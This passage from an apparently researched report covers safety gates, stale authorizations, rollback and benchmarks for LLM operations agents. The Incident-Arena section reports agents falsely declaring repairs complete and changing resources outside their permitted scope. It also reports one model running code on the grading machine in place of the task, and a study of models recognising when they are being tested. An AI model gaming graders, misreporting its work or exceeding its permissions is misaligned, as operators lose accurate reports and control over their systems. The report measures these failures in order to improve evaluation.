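A fixed limit on blast radius can also put a larger share of a system at risk as the system shrinks. If an agent may act on at most two servers at a time, it puts a tenth of the checkout at risk when the company runs twenty servers, but half after cost cuts reduce them to four.

In *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2026), engineers at Huawei, Cisco and other companies, observe that permissions set for typical tasks are too tight for unusual ones, which pushes companies to grant broader access than most tasks need. They describe short-lived credentials with narrow scope as current best practice. An expiry date at least gives companies an occasion to review the permission, unless a script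 renews it automatically.

### A check that expires before the action

The limits above go out of date over months, but a check can go out of date in the minutes between when it passes and when the agent acts.

Suppose the checkout runs on six servers, and a gate requires at least four to stay in service. The agent finds that two servers are low on memory and proposes to restart them. Meanwhile, an ordinary maintenance tool is about to install a security patch.

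| Time | Event | What the gate calculates | Servers in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent proposes restarting two servers and waits for approval | 6 − 2 = 4, allow | 6 |
| 10:05 | The maintenance tool takes a third server out for patching | 6 − 1 = 5, allow | 5 |
| 10:15 | An engineer approves, and the agent restarts its two servers | No new check | 3 |

Both calculations were correct. The agent and the maintenance tool worked on different servers, so a search for conflicting changes would find nothing. They conflict only because both reduce the number of servers left, which the gate depends on.

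Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, uses the term stale authorization for cases where a system acts on permission after the facts behind it have changed. In Peng's example, a team may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Each request is within the limit by itself, but both go through, and the team has spent 11. When a person's approval causes the delay between the check and the action, Peng calls it a stale approval. Computer scientists have long known the general pattern as a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

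Infrastructure can change in many ways between the safety check on an action and its execution. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) gives the example of an action that is certified as safe but executed after another process has changed firewall rules, replaced access keys or shut down the machines involved. LLM agents probably lengthen the delay, because they may reason for minutes between reading the system's state and changing it, and the riskiest actions wait longest for approval.

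There is little research on how often agents make this mistake. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, found only two papers on it. One of them, *Mind the Gap* (2025), combined three defences: rewriting prompts, watching for risky sequences of tool calls, and merging the check and the action into one tool. On a benchmark of 66 tasks, none of them about operations, the defences together lowered the share of runs with the mistake from 12% to 8%.

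### Amazon's outage of October 2025

The largest well-documented case of a stale check in recent operations occurred in conventional automation, without an LLM, at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. On 19 and 20 October 2025, the fault disrupted a large part of AWS's services in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how it happened.

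DynamoDB is a database service that customers and many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the addresses of machines. DynamoDB has so many machines that software maintains its DNS records. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently so that updates continue if one copy fails.

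Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one already in place. It then updates a list of addresses, or endpoints, one at a time. This normally takes very little time. On 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow and had to retry several endpoints. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to every endpoint.

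The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had passed long before, and the result was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this removed every address for the endpoint. The records were left in an inconsistent state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand.

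Connections to DynamoDB began failing at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS records as the source by 12:38 am and had restored them by 2:25 am. But by then, the servers that manage virtual machine launches had lost contact with the machines under them and tried to reconnect to them all at once. The work piled up faster than the servers could finish it, and engineers had no established recovery procedure. Launches and connections did not return to normal until 1:50 pm.

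The Enactors used transactions to avoid interfering with each other. Each update took effect completely or not at all, so two Enactors could never leave an endpoint with half of one plan and half of another. But transactions did not stop an Enactor from applying a complete, valid plan that was very old. The clean-up assumed that nothing would be using a plan many generations old, which had always been reasonable.

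Later that night, another automated system went wrong in a similar way. It checked the health of load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, and it put new machines into service before their network configuration had arrived. The machines were healthy but failed the checks, so the system removed them from service, then restored them when the next check passed. Engineers eventually switched off the automatic failover.

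AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections against wrong plans. It also announced a cap on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The cap's main advantage is that it works even when the health checks are wrong.

### Unsafe steps and outdated rollbacks

A gate that checks only the final state can miss failures during the change. Suppose routers A and B each have their own link to a data centre, but A currently sends its traffic through B. An agent proposes that A use its own link and B send its traffic through A. Both arrangements deliver every packet. But if B changes first, the routers send packets back and forth until A changes, and none reach the data centre. Changing A first avoids this loop.

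Drift can make a previously safe order of updates unsafe, for example if A now takes a minute to accept a new configuration and B takes a second. Longer sequences of actions have the same problem. Wu and colleagues note that guardrails typically evaluate one input or output at a time, and that there is no well-defined way to judge the combined effect of several individually valid steps.

Rollback is supposed to undo harmful changes that the gates miss, but the saved state can also go out of date. Suppose the agent saves the checkout's configuration at 10:00 and then changes a setting. At 10:20, the security team removes a leaked password from the same configuration. At 10:30, the agent decides that its change did not help and restores the 10:00 copy, which still contains the leaked password. The rollback applies an outdated configuration, just as the slow Enactor applied an outdated plan.

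A database can undo its own transactions, but an agent's work is harder to undo because it can span many systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that one task may edit files, insert database rows, change a configuration and call a web service, and that each of these systems tracks versions in its own way or not at all. Undoing one agent's work must also leave other agents' work intact. Sometimes an agent cannot tell whether there is anything to undo. *KedgeFlow* (2026) describes requests that time out, leaving the agent unsure whether the cloud provider carried them out. If the agent repeats such a request, it may make the change twice.

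### What 300 safe actions show

No gate can model everything, so Bilal and colleagues also express a limit on risk as a probability:

$$\Pr(V(a_t, E) = 1) \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $V$ equals 1 if action $a_t$, taken on evidence $E$, violates a policy or an invariant, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability the company will accept. Suppose the company sets $\varepsilon$ at 1%, and its agent has taken 300 actions without a violation. If each action had the same probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

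$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The agent just meets the limit. (A handy approximation for the bound is 3 divided by the number of clean actions.)

Now suppose that engineers materially changed the system after action 150. The first 150 actions show how the agent behaved in a system that no longer exists. Only the later 150 count, and the bound is

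$$1 - 0.05^{1/150} \approx 0.0198.$$

The agent now misses the 1% limit, although it has violated no rule. An agent that was perfectly safe before the change and violates a rule in 2% of its actions afterwards would still produce this clean record about one time in twenty. The 1% figure for all 300 actions is still a valid bound on the average probability of a violation over that period, but the company needs to know the probability that the next action will violate a rule.

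Immediately after a change there is no useful bound, and after ten clean actions the bound is still 26%. If an agent acts so rarely that it takes only 100 actions between one material change and the next, its record since the latest change can never support a bound below about 3%, however many years it has been in service.

Even these figures assume that the actions are independent, that every violation is noticed, and that future incidents will resemble past ones. Operations data often break these assumptions. If the 300 actions came from 30 incidents, and the agent did much the same thing ten times in each, the evidence is closer to 30 cases and the bound is about 9.5%. If monitoring catches only half of the violations, the bound doubles. Bilal and colleagues therefore want the probability estimated over a declared range of incidents and disturbances, with violations judged independently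 of the agent.

Engineers have to judge whether a change is "material". A new database probably should reset the agent's record, at least for actions that touch the database, but a new colour for the checkout button should not. A company that can defend such distinctions can keep more of its old data. It should draw them before looking at the results, because people will be tempted to call a change immaterial when the alternative is to start counting again.

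A 1% limit still allows an average of three violations over the next 300 actions, and an agent exactly at the limit has a 95% chance of at least one. That is far too many for an action that could expose the payment database. A company that wants a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 actions without a violation in an unchanged system.

### Rechecking at the moment of execution

The obvious fix for a stale check is to repeat it immediately before acting. In the six-server example, a second check at 10:15 would have stopped the restart, because only five servers were in service and the restart would have left three.

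This works only if nothing changes between the second check and the action. If the maintenance tool removes its server in the second between them, the same failure occurs. Databases solve this by treating the check and the write as one indivisible step. Peng's prototype, MasuGate, does the same for agents' actions, so every action must be one that the rules would have allowed in the state immediately before it took effect. Alternatively, the agent could reserve its two servers at 10:00, and the maintenance tool would have to wait until the engineer had decided. Reservations keep an approval valid but can delay other work, especially if the engineer is asleep. MasuGate prevented stale authorizations in Peng's tests, which used scripted workflows with no LLM.

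*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties an approval to one execution in one state. If a manager approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval lapses. Likewise, an approval to restart the two servers could lapse as soon as a third server went out of service.

The recheck has to cover the facts that may have changed. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a test with live models in which one session read a protected file and queued a change to it for approval. A second session then got approval for its own change and wrote a newer version of the file. When the first session's approval came through, the software rechecked the requester, the target file, the type of operation and the version of the permissions, but not the version of the file, so it overwrote the newer one. The test was a single run built as a counterexample, so it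 shows that the failure can occur but not how often.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out when version checks block an outdated authorization. Every route to the protected system must pass through the check, the record of the current state must be accurate, and the enforcement must cover the effect in question. An engineer who logs in to a server directly bypasses the check, and late telemetry makes the record inaccurate.

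The delay seems tolerable. *Cordon* (2026) measured 45 risky workflows that used several tools. Wrapping the actions in transactions and approving all of them raised the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. Rejecting the risky ones lowered it to 23.6 seconds, because those workflows ended early. These times include waiting for approval, which would take much longer if the agent had to wake someone at night.

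An agent can recheck the facts and still apply an outdated rule. Suppose a team required at least four servers when the checkout handled 200 purchases a minute. If it now handles 2,000, an up-to-date server count shows whether the rule is met, but not whether the checkout has enough servers.

### Verifying the network

Networks have a stronger kind of gate than most software. A network verifier calculates what would happen to every possible packet, whereas a test covers only the few packets it sends. The verifier can therefore show that no packet from the internet reaches the payment database, or give an example of one that does.

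Before a change is deployed, Batfish, an open-source verifier, reads the router and firewall configuration files, calculates the resulting forwarding tables, and checks them against the invariants. VeriFlow works on running networks in which a central controller sends forwarding rules to the switches. It checks each new rule before it takes effect, and stays fast by examining only the packets that the rule affects. Because it checks rules one by one, it can also catch a temporary forwarding loop partway through a change, which a check of the final state would miss.

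Topology change is one form of drift that verifiers handle well. A company can quickly check the same invariants against the new network, without needing hundreds of clean actions. An LLM's mistakes don't weaken the result, because the verifier doesn't rely on the LLM's reasoning.

Batfish verifies only the network described in the configuration files. If an engineer has changed a router by hand and $\Delta_t$ is above zero, the proof applies to a network that differs from the running one. VeriFlow checks the rules that the controller sends, but a switch may install a rule late or fail to install it. Both tools depend on people to add an invariant for the second payment database. They also miss many checkout failures, because a rollback that erases loyalty points or a restart that overloads a database can leave every route correct.

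### Undoing failed repairs

Instead of preventing every bad action, a system can try to reverse those that turn out badly. Stratus does this for cloud services. It is a group of LLM agents that detect, diagnose and repair faults, with an additional agent that undoes failed repairs. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, define the severity of a fault as a weighted sum

$$\mu(s) = w_1 |A| + w_2 |V| + w_3 |L|,$$

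which counts active alerts $A$, broken service targets $V$ and unhealthy machines $L$ in state $s$. Before a repair, Stratus records the state. It then executes up to 20 commands and measures severity again. If severity is no higher than before and nothing has crashed, the repair stands. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands in the opposite order, and Stratus can try something else.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, severity after a completed or reversed repair never exceeds its level when Stratus first detected the fault. They call this property transactional no-regression. The proof needs exact undo, a bounded number of commands, and only one agent writing at a time. Stratus refuses actions it cannot undo or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

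Using GPT-4o, Stratus repaired 9 of 13 faults in AIOpsLab, while the best other agent repaired 6. On ITBench, a similar benchmark, it repaired 9 of 18 faults (50%), compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. In a further experiment on the 13 AIOpsLab faults, Stratus repaired 2 when limited to a single attempt per fault and 3 when it could retry but not undo. Most of the improvement therefore came from undo, apparently because failed repairs left the system in a state where later attempts were unlikely to succeed. The full version took an average of 812 seconds per problem, compared with 73 for the single-attempt version.

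The ITBench result is weaker than it looks. In eight problems, Stratus exploited injected faults that disappeared when the affected programs restarted. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work in real systems, where a wrong configuration stays wrong after a restart. The samples are also small. The model dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better, but they would not make the proof's assumptions more accurate.

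Those assumptions can fail under drift. The lock that ensures a single writer covers only Stratus's own agents, so if an engineer or deployment tool changes the same resource during a repair, an undo can erase that change. The proof also assumes the system does not change while agents only read from it. In a live service, disks keep filling and customers keep arriving, so severity can rise above the starting level without any action by an agent.

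The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during a repair. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an attempted fix raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30 before Stratus returns it to 15. Customers experience the rise to 30, although other agents see only the 15 before and after. The measure $\mu$ also doesn't capture everything that matters, since a repair that deletes loyalty points may well clear every alert and count as an improvement. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) places the evidence for Stratus two levels below that for agents with long records in production.

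### Small, reversible actions and the 2026 draft

The remaining approach is to keep each action so small that a mistake does little harm. *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) takes this approach further than most proposals. Smith and Pai submitted this set of rules for network devices in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one is an individual submission with no formal standing. It expired on 25 September 2026, according to its header, but it still shows in detail what strict limits would look like.

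Under the draft, an LLM could only propose actions, and separate software would check and execute them. Each action would have to appear both in a catalogue fixed by the developers and on a list approved by the operator. It would affect exactly one target, such as an interface or a connection to a neighbouring router. Before acting, the agent would have to record the target's current state, or leave the target alone if it could not. Afterwards it would have to collect fresh telemetry and reverse the change if the target's condition had not improved.

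By default, the agent could make up to five repairs an hour, three a day on any one target, and one irreversible change a day on any one target. It stopped making repairs whenever it could not reach a person, or while routers were recalculating their routes after a disturbance. It could never delete a section of configuration, change routing policy or run arbitrary commands, even if the operator told it to.

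Several of these limits should remain valid because they assume little about the network. A cap of five repairs an hour means the same thing after the topology changes, and requiring fresh telemetry directly addresses stale evidence. Other limits depend on facts that can change. The draft identifies management interfaces, which engineers need to reach a device, partly by names that contain "mgmt" or "management". Smith and Pai recognise the danger of relying on names alone and require that operators also be able to list protected resources themselves, but someone still has to keep that list up to date. The catalogue marks every action as reversible or irreversible, but an action's reversibility can change, as it did when the loyalty points moved into the checkout's database. The draft would also keep the recorded states for at least a year by default so that operators can restore them by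 hand at any time, but restoring a state from eleven months ago may be dangerous.

Limiting an agent to small actions also rules out many useful repairs. The draft forbids sequences in which later steps depend on the outcome of earlier ones, such as moving traffic off a link, changing the link and moving the traffic back. People would have to do such work themselves, so the added safety would come with longer outages.

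For drift, the more important gap in the draft is that it would not require operators to review the rules when the network changes. It would require a review before deployment, after a significant change to the agent such as a new model, and after any incident in which the agent's actions had unintended consequences. It would also require periodic reviews, and recommends one a year. If a company cancelled one of a branch office's two links the day after its annual review, the agent could keep restarting the remaining router for a year, unless an outage prompted someone to check the rules.

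## What do current benchmarks measure, and what do they hold fixed?

A company also has to find out how well an agent works within the limits it sets, and most published evidence on this comes from benchmarks. An operations benchmark has four parts: an application, a fault that the builders inject, tools for the agent to investigate with, and a grader that decides whether the agent succeeded. For the slow checkout, the builders could run a small online shop, slow down its discount service, and give the agent access to the logs and traces. They know the right answer because they caused the fault, whereas engineers may argue for weeks about the cause of a real outage.

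### Recorded and live systems

Some benchmarks use recorded data. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems, with over 68 GB of telemetry. The agent searches a 30-minute window for the faulty component, the reason for the fault and the time it began, and it gets a point only if its whole answer is right. Every agent sees the same data in every run. But a repair cannot change recorded data, so OpenRCA can only test diagnosis.

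AIOpsLab and IBM's ITBench run live applications on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs over a group of machines (a cluster) and restarts those that crash. The agent can change the system, and the grader checks the result. According to *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a repair passes in AIOpsLab if every service is up afterwards, and in ITBench if the alert clears. These checks are fairly lenient. On ITBench, Stratus, the agent with an undo function, sometimes passed just by restarting programs.

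Scores have risen quickly where anyone has kept measuring them:

| Benchmark | Task | Early score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | Diagnosis from recordings | 11.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, January 2025) | 34.9% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| ITBench-AA | Diagnosis from recordings | 47% (Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026) | 56.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| ITBench | Repair of live systems | 9.2% (the benchmark's own agent) | 50% (Stratus, 2025) |
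| AIOpsLab | Repair of live systems | 6 of 13 faults (best agent before Stratus) | 9 of 13 faults (Stratus, 2025) |

The later OpenRCA score comes from the leaderboard site LLM Stats, which lists no other model's score, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models. For AIOpsLab, Wizwand's *Autonomous Incident Management on AIOpsLab full benchmark (86 tasks)* lists a March 2026 result in which a system called AOI detected every fault, counting the best of several attempts. Detecting a fault is much easier than repairing it, so this result doesn't continue the series in the table. The benchmark had also grown to 86 tasks, from the 48 that Fu and colleagues count in its original paper.

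The 9.2% and 56.2% in the ITBench rows are not directly comparable. The 56.2% is from the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. ITBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis (2026) built with IBM, uses saved snapshots of incidents, tests no repairs, and penalises agents for naming components that did not cause the incident. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 and scored about 46%.

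An average over several systems can also hide where an agent does well. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, ran 16 diagnosis methods on 11 systems from three families of benchmarks, including OpenRCA. They point out that a lead in the pooled score does not show which systems the method leads on. A company runs only its own systems, so the top-ranked method may be the wrong one for it.

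### Correct diagnoses with missing evidence

In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure how often agents name the right cause of a fault without having established it. They injected 754 faults of 57 types into two demonstration applications, an online shop with 11 services and a ticket-booking system with 41. For each fault, they confirmed that the expected symptoms appeared and then saved what 12 diagnostic tools would return, on average 599 responses per case for the shop and 1,708 for the booking system. Agents query these saved responses, so they can choose their own line of investigation, and two agents that make the same query get the same answer.

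Wang and colleagues also wrote down which facts would justify each diagnosis. In one case, no requests reached the shop's currency service. Its routing rule accepted only copies of the service with the label "production", and the running copies did not have that label. Let $M_1$ be the fact that the rule matches no copies, $M_2$ the label that the rule demands, and $M_3$ the labels that the copies actually have. The application's configuration file shows both the demanded and the actual labels, and finding them there is $M_4$. The evidence is complete if

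$$M_1 \wedge [M_4 \vee (M_2 \wedge M_3)]$$

is true, where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". An agent that found $M_1$ and $M_2$ and then stopped could easily guess the fault, but it would not have checked whether the copies lacked the label.

On the shop, GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis in 68% of cases and collected complete evidence in 39%. In 33.1% of all cases, its diagnosis was right and its evidence incomplete. The reverse, complete evidence and a wrong diagnosis, occurred in only 3.9%. The most accurate of the eleven models on the shop, GLM-5.1, was right in 78% of cases and had complete evidence in 65%. (Fu and colleagues quote an accuracy of 0.76 and complete evidence in 0.38 for Cloud-OpsBench, perhaps from an earlier version.)

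Wang and colleagues checked by hand whether agents had found valid evidence that the annotators missed, using 100 investigations with a correct diagnosis but incomplete evidence. The agent had taken a valid route missing from the annotations in only five of them. In 73, it had stopped at a telling error message without checking the setting or resource behind it. In the other 22, the evidence fitted several faults and the agent had guessed.

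On a benchmark where error messages never change their meaning, an agent that stops at a message pointing to a fault gets the same accuracy score as one that checks further. Stopping there is often sensible, and experienced engineers do it too. If the message has always meant the same fault, further checks only take extra time. But stopping at the message fails under concept shift, for example once the checkout's timeout message no longer means a full disk.

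Other benchmarks give similar results. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that OpenRCA's successor, OpenRCA 2.0, found that the evidence did not support a large share of correct answers. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that OpenRCA's own agent often leaves some files unread and settles on the first anomaly it finds. ORCA-bench has 1,079 tasks on recorded telemetry, including 195 in which nothing is wrong. According to Fu and colleagues, the weakest model on ORCA-bench invented an implausible root cause in 40% of its reports.

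### From diagnosis to repair

Even with a well-supported diagnosis, an agent must still choose a repair. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan et al., 2026) introduces R2Act, a benchmark built from 302 incidents in the same demonstration shop. For each incident, R2Act lists the repairs that would work and some tempting ones that would not. A proposed repair is valid if it combines a suitable operation with a permitted target.

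Qi and colleagues tested five LLMs that could look up similar incidents. The models named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a model correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, its repair was valid in only 38.0% to 60.5% of cases, depending on the model. A fixed table that assigns one repair to each type of fault was right 59.9% of the time when given the true diagnosis, nearly matching the best LLM. All five models did well when the usual remedy was the right one, such as adding servers when the processors were overloaded. None proposed a valid repair for any of the DNS faults, where restarting the service leaves the faulty DNS rule in place.

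These failure rates probably overstate harm somewhat. Almost 30% of the invalid repairs used a plausible operation but failed because the plan was incomplete or badly structured, which a person reading the plan might have corrected. Qi and colleagues also ran one model's repairs on a live cluster, and all 146 of its valid repairs restored the service. But they counted a repair as successful only if it was also on their list, so this experiment could not show whether any of the "invalid" repairs would have worked.

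Results for databases are similar and include a human comparison. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of PostgreSQL databases with 106 different problems. In 848 runs, the agents diagnosed 32.7% of the problems, achieved the required outcome in 19.6%, and did so without breaking a safety rule in 12.4%. The best agent reached 17.9% on the last measure, and human database administrators reached 93.4%. The 848 runs work out at one attempt per system and problem, so small differences between agents mean little. The 75-point gap between the best agent and the humans is large enough to be meaningful, although some of the systems tested use GPT-5.5, which newer models have overtaken.

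### Incident-Arena

Incident-Arena, which appeared in October 2026, has the most demanding of these graders. Fu and colleagues wrote 20 repair tasks, 13 of them in a workplace chat system they built themselves, six in the business software Frappe and one in the online shop Saleor. Frappe and Saleor are open-source applications that companies use. The faults are in the configuration, the running state or the code. Agents get narrow permissions and one hour.

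When the agent says it has finished, or its hour runs out, the system must pass two gates. These grade a repair after the agent has made it, unlike the gates that stop an action in advance. The outcome gate measures response times, errors and the share of successful requests during 180 seconds of fresh traffic. The safety gate restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also checks that protected data are intact and that the agent changed only what the task permitted. The grading does not use an LLM.

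Fu and colleagues tested ten models at every available level of reasoning effort, with three attempts per task at each level, for a total of 3,000 trials. They report a best pass rate of 64.3%. Elsewhere they give 65% for GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest level, but their table of individual trials shows 36 passes out of 60 at that level, or 60.0%. (Leaving out four failed trials would raise 60.0% to 64.3%, but this explanation is a guess.) Averaged over all its levels, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of trials. The 95% interval is wide, from 43% to 74%, because there are only 20 tasks. The model would pass an estimated 33% of tasks five times out of five.

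The combined results of the two gates are more informative than the ranking:

| | Passed the safety gate | Failed the safety gate |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the outcome gate | 1,139 | 990 |
| Failed the outcome gate | 246 | 625 |

The pass rate was 38% with both gates and would have been 71% with the outcome gate alone. In one chat task, traffic recovered in all 150 trials, but 135 of the repairs were unsafe, temporary or outside the permitted scope. AIOpsLab and ITBench grade repairs by something closer to the outcome gate, so their scores may well include many such repairs.

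Fu and colleagues sorted the failures into classes, and a trial can belong to more than one class. They count 1,948 failures in this classification, but the gate results add up to 1,861, so the shares below are approximate.

| Class of failure | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A planted fault, or the damage it had done, was still there | 809 | 42% |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 | 40% |
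| The agent declared success before the service had recovered | 756 | 39% |
| The agent changed something outside the permitted list | 448 | 23% |
| The agent never declared that it had finished | 317 | 16% |

Agents often made only partial repairs. In the twelve tasks with several faults, they carried out only part of the reference solution in 595 trials, and declared the repair complete in 549 of those. Only 15 of the 595 trials passed.

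Agents often failed even after finding the right actions. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials, they took every action in the reference solution, but 672 of these trials still failed. About half of those failed only the outcome gate, typically because a backlog or some duplicated records remained. Most of the others failed the safety gate because the agent then made another change, such as raising a database connection limit that it had already set correctly.

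More reasoning did little to prevent this. Among the eight models with five levels of reasoning effort, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average cost per trial more than doubled.

Incident-Arena also ranks models differently from ITBench-AA. GPT-5.6 Sol leads ITBench-AA but came fifth in Incident-Arena, averaged over effort levels. GPT-6 Astra came first in Incident-Arena but is outside the top three of ITBench-AA. The two benchmarks use different software around the models, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a company that wants an agent to make repairs should not choose it by its diagnosis score.

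### Leaked answers, weak graders and recognised tests

A score can also be misleading if the agent's instructions or the incident data hint at the answer. Kuvshinova and Jin (2026) checked their own diagnosis agent for this in *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents*. On 19 recorded ITBench incidents, the agent reached an F1 score of 0.95 for naming the root cause. When they removed hints about particular kinds of fault from its instructions, the score fell to 0.70, barely above the 0.68 of an older version. Much of the remaining success came from incidents in which the labelled root cause was the fault injector, which was visible in the data but would not be present in a real outage.

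Answers can also leak through training data, since models learn from public web pages and many benchmarks are public. Fu and colleagues planted new faults in their applications and blocked the agents' access to code-hosting sites, but neither step protects a benchmark for long after publication. If later models train on the tasks, their scores will rise even if they are no better at other repairs. Scores from different years therefore become harder to compare the longer the tasks stay the same.

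Graders also have weaknesses. Fu and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, in which 7.8% of all patches were counted as correct but failed the developers' own tests. Agents may also attack the grader. In an earlier version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 found a way to run its own code on the grading machine and used this instead of completing the task. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a badly built environment that left out some of the submission criteria.

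Replacing fixed checks with an LLM judge creates another problem, because the results can vary widely with the choice of LLM. When Fu and colleagues had four LLMs look for signs of cheating in the same 2,272 trials, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15% and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68%. These verdicts did not affect the pass rates.

Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested. In a study that Fu and colleagues cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro separated test transcripts from real ones with an AUC of 0.83, which means that, given one of each, it would rate the test transcript as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that detects a test might take more care than it would at work, or look for the grader. Fu and colleagues therefore kept their instructions short and plain and removed phrasing that looked machine-written. It is hard to know how well this works, because the clean cluster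 and the staged fault in the application may also be clues.

### What Incident-Arena holds fixed

All these problems can distort a score even for a system that never changes. Operators whose systems do change face a further problem, because the features that make Incident-Arena's results reproducible also exclude drift from the benchmark.

| Design choice | Reason for it | Drift it excludes |
|---|---|---|
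| Every application stays at one exact version | All agents face the same software | Deployments, upgrades and new dependencies |
| Every trial starts on a new cluster | One agent's changes cannot affect the next trial | Forgotten manual repairs and other configuration drift |
| The builders plant each fault and know a fix | The grader can check the result without an LLM | New kinds of fault and a changing mix of faults |
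| One measurement of the healthy system sets the thresholds | All repairs have to meet the same standard | Growth that changes what is normal |
| All agents on a task get the same instructions and tools | No agent has an advantage | Renamed log fields, changed defaults and new permissions |
| The agent works for an hour, and grading traffic runs for three minutes | Thousands of trials remain practical | Slow leaks and repairs that fail days later |

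The table leaves out the agent. Fu and colleagues list the harness version used for each model, and their scores apply only to those versions. Even within the study, Claude Opus 5.5 ran with a newer version of Claude Code than the other Claude models. Each trial also starts afresh, so the scores don't measure how an agent performs after six months of collecting notes and procedures, some of which will be out of date.

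Every task in Incident-Arena also contains a fault, so an agent that always finds something to change would lose no points for doing so. In production, some alerts are false, and the right response is to leave the system alone. ORCA-bench has 195 tasks without a fault, which can reveal whether an agent makes unnecessary changes.

Incident-Arena's systems change during a trial. In 15 of the 20 tasks, the fault emerges only under load, so the agent sees the system getting worse as it works. In the control loop's notation, the state $x_t$ changes, while the rules $P$ and $O$, which determine how the system responds and what the tools show, stay fixed. The benchmark is therefore a good test of incident handling, but it doesn't test whether the agent notices that knowledge from last month is out of date.

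One side experiment comes closer to drift. Fu and colleagues modified a Frappe task so that a process the agent could not reach reintroduced the database fault about once a second. In the normal version, one agent repaired the fault and correctly reported success in all 17 trials. In the modified version, no repair could last, but the agent reported success in 11 of 17 trials, each time after making a test entry in the database before the fault returned. Fu and colleagues used the experiment to test their grader, which rejected all 11 false reports, and they draw no conclusion about agents from it. Still, the mistake resembles the stale check in Amazon's outage, because the agent relied on a test result that was correct for less than a second.

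### The case for fixed conditions

Wang and colleagues give a good reason for excluding drift from benchmarks in their paper on Cloud-OpsBench. The same injected fault can be mild in one live run and severe in the next, depending on the traffic, which machine runs which program and how many failed requests are being retried. If one agent gets the mild version and another the severe one, nobody can tell how much of the difference in their results is due to the agents. Repeating the runs averages out some of this variation, but every run needs a clean system, time to warm up, a check that the fault has taken effect and a clean-up afterwards. Wang and colleagues accept that the variation is useful for testing robustness, but they object to comparing agents under it.

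Kuvshinova and Jin also tried their agent on a live cluster, but the alerts and traces were too unstable for them to score the results. Wang and colleagues discarded 46 of 800 candidate faults because these did not produce stable or diagnosable symptoms. That was reasonable for a benchmark, but engineers in production have to handle incidents with intermittent symptoms too.

What an operator needs to know, however, is a different quantity from the one a benchmark estimates. Let $s(a, v)$ be the success rate of agent $a$ on version $v$ of a system. A benchmark compares agents $a$ and $b$ on one version,

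$$s(a, v_0) - s(b, v_0),$$

and because $v_0$ is the same for both, the difference must come from the agents or from chance. A company that tested its agent in March and has since changed its logs and its database needs to know

$$s(a, v_1) - s(a, v_0),$$

where $v_1$ is the system as it is in June. More trials on $v_0$ make the comparison between agents more precise, but they reveal nothing about $s(a, v_1)$. Suppose agent $a$ succeeds in 64% of trials on $v_0$ and agent $b$ in 54%. If $a$ depends on the exact wording of the logs and $b$ does not, $a$ might fall to 40% on $v_1$ while $b$ falls to 52%. The company would then have chosen the wrong agent on the strength of a perfectly sound benchmark.

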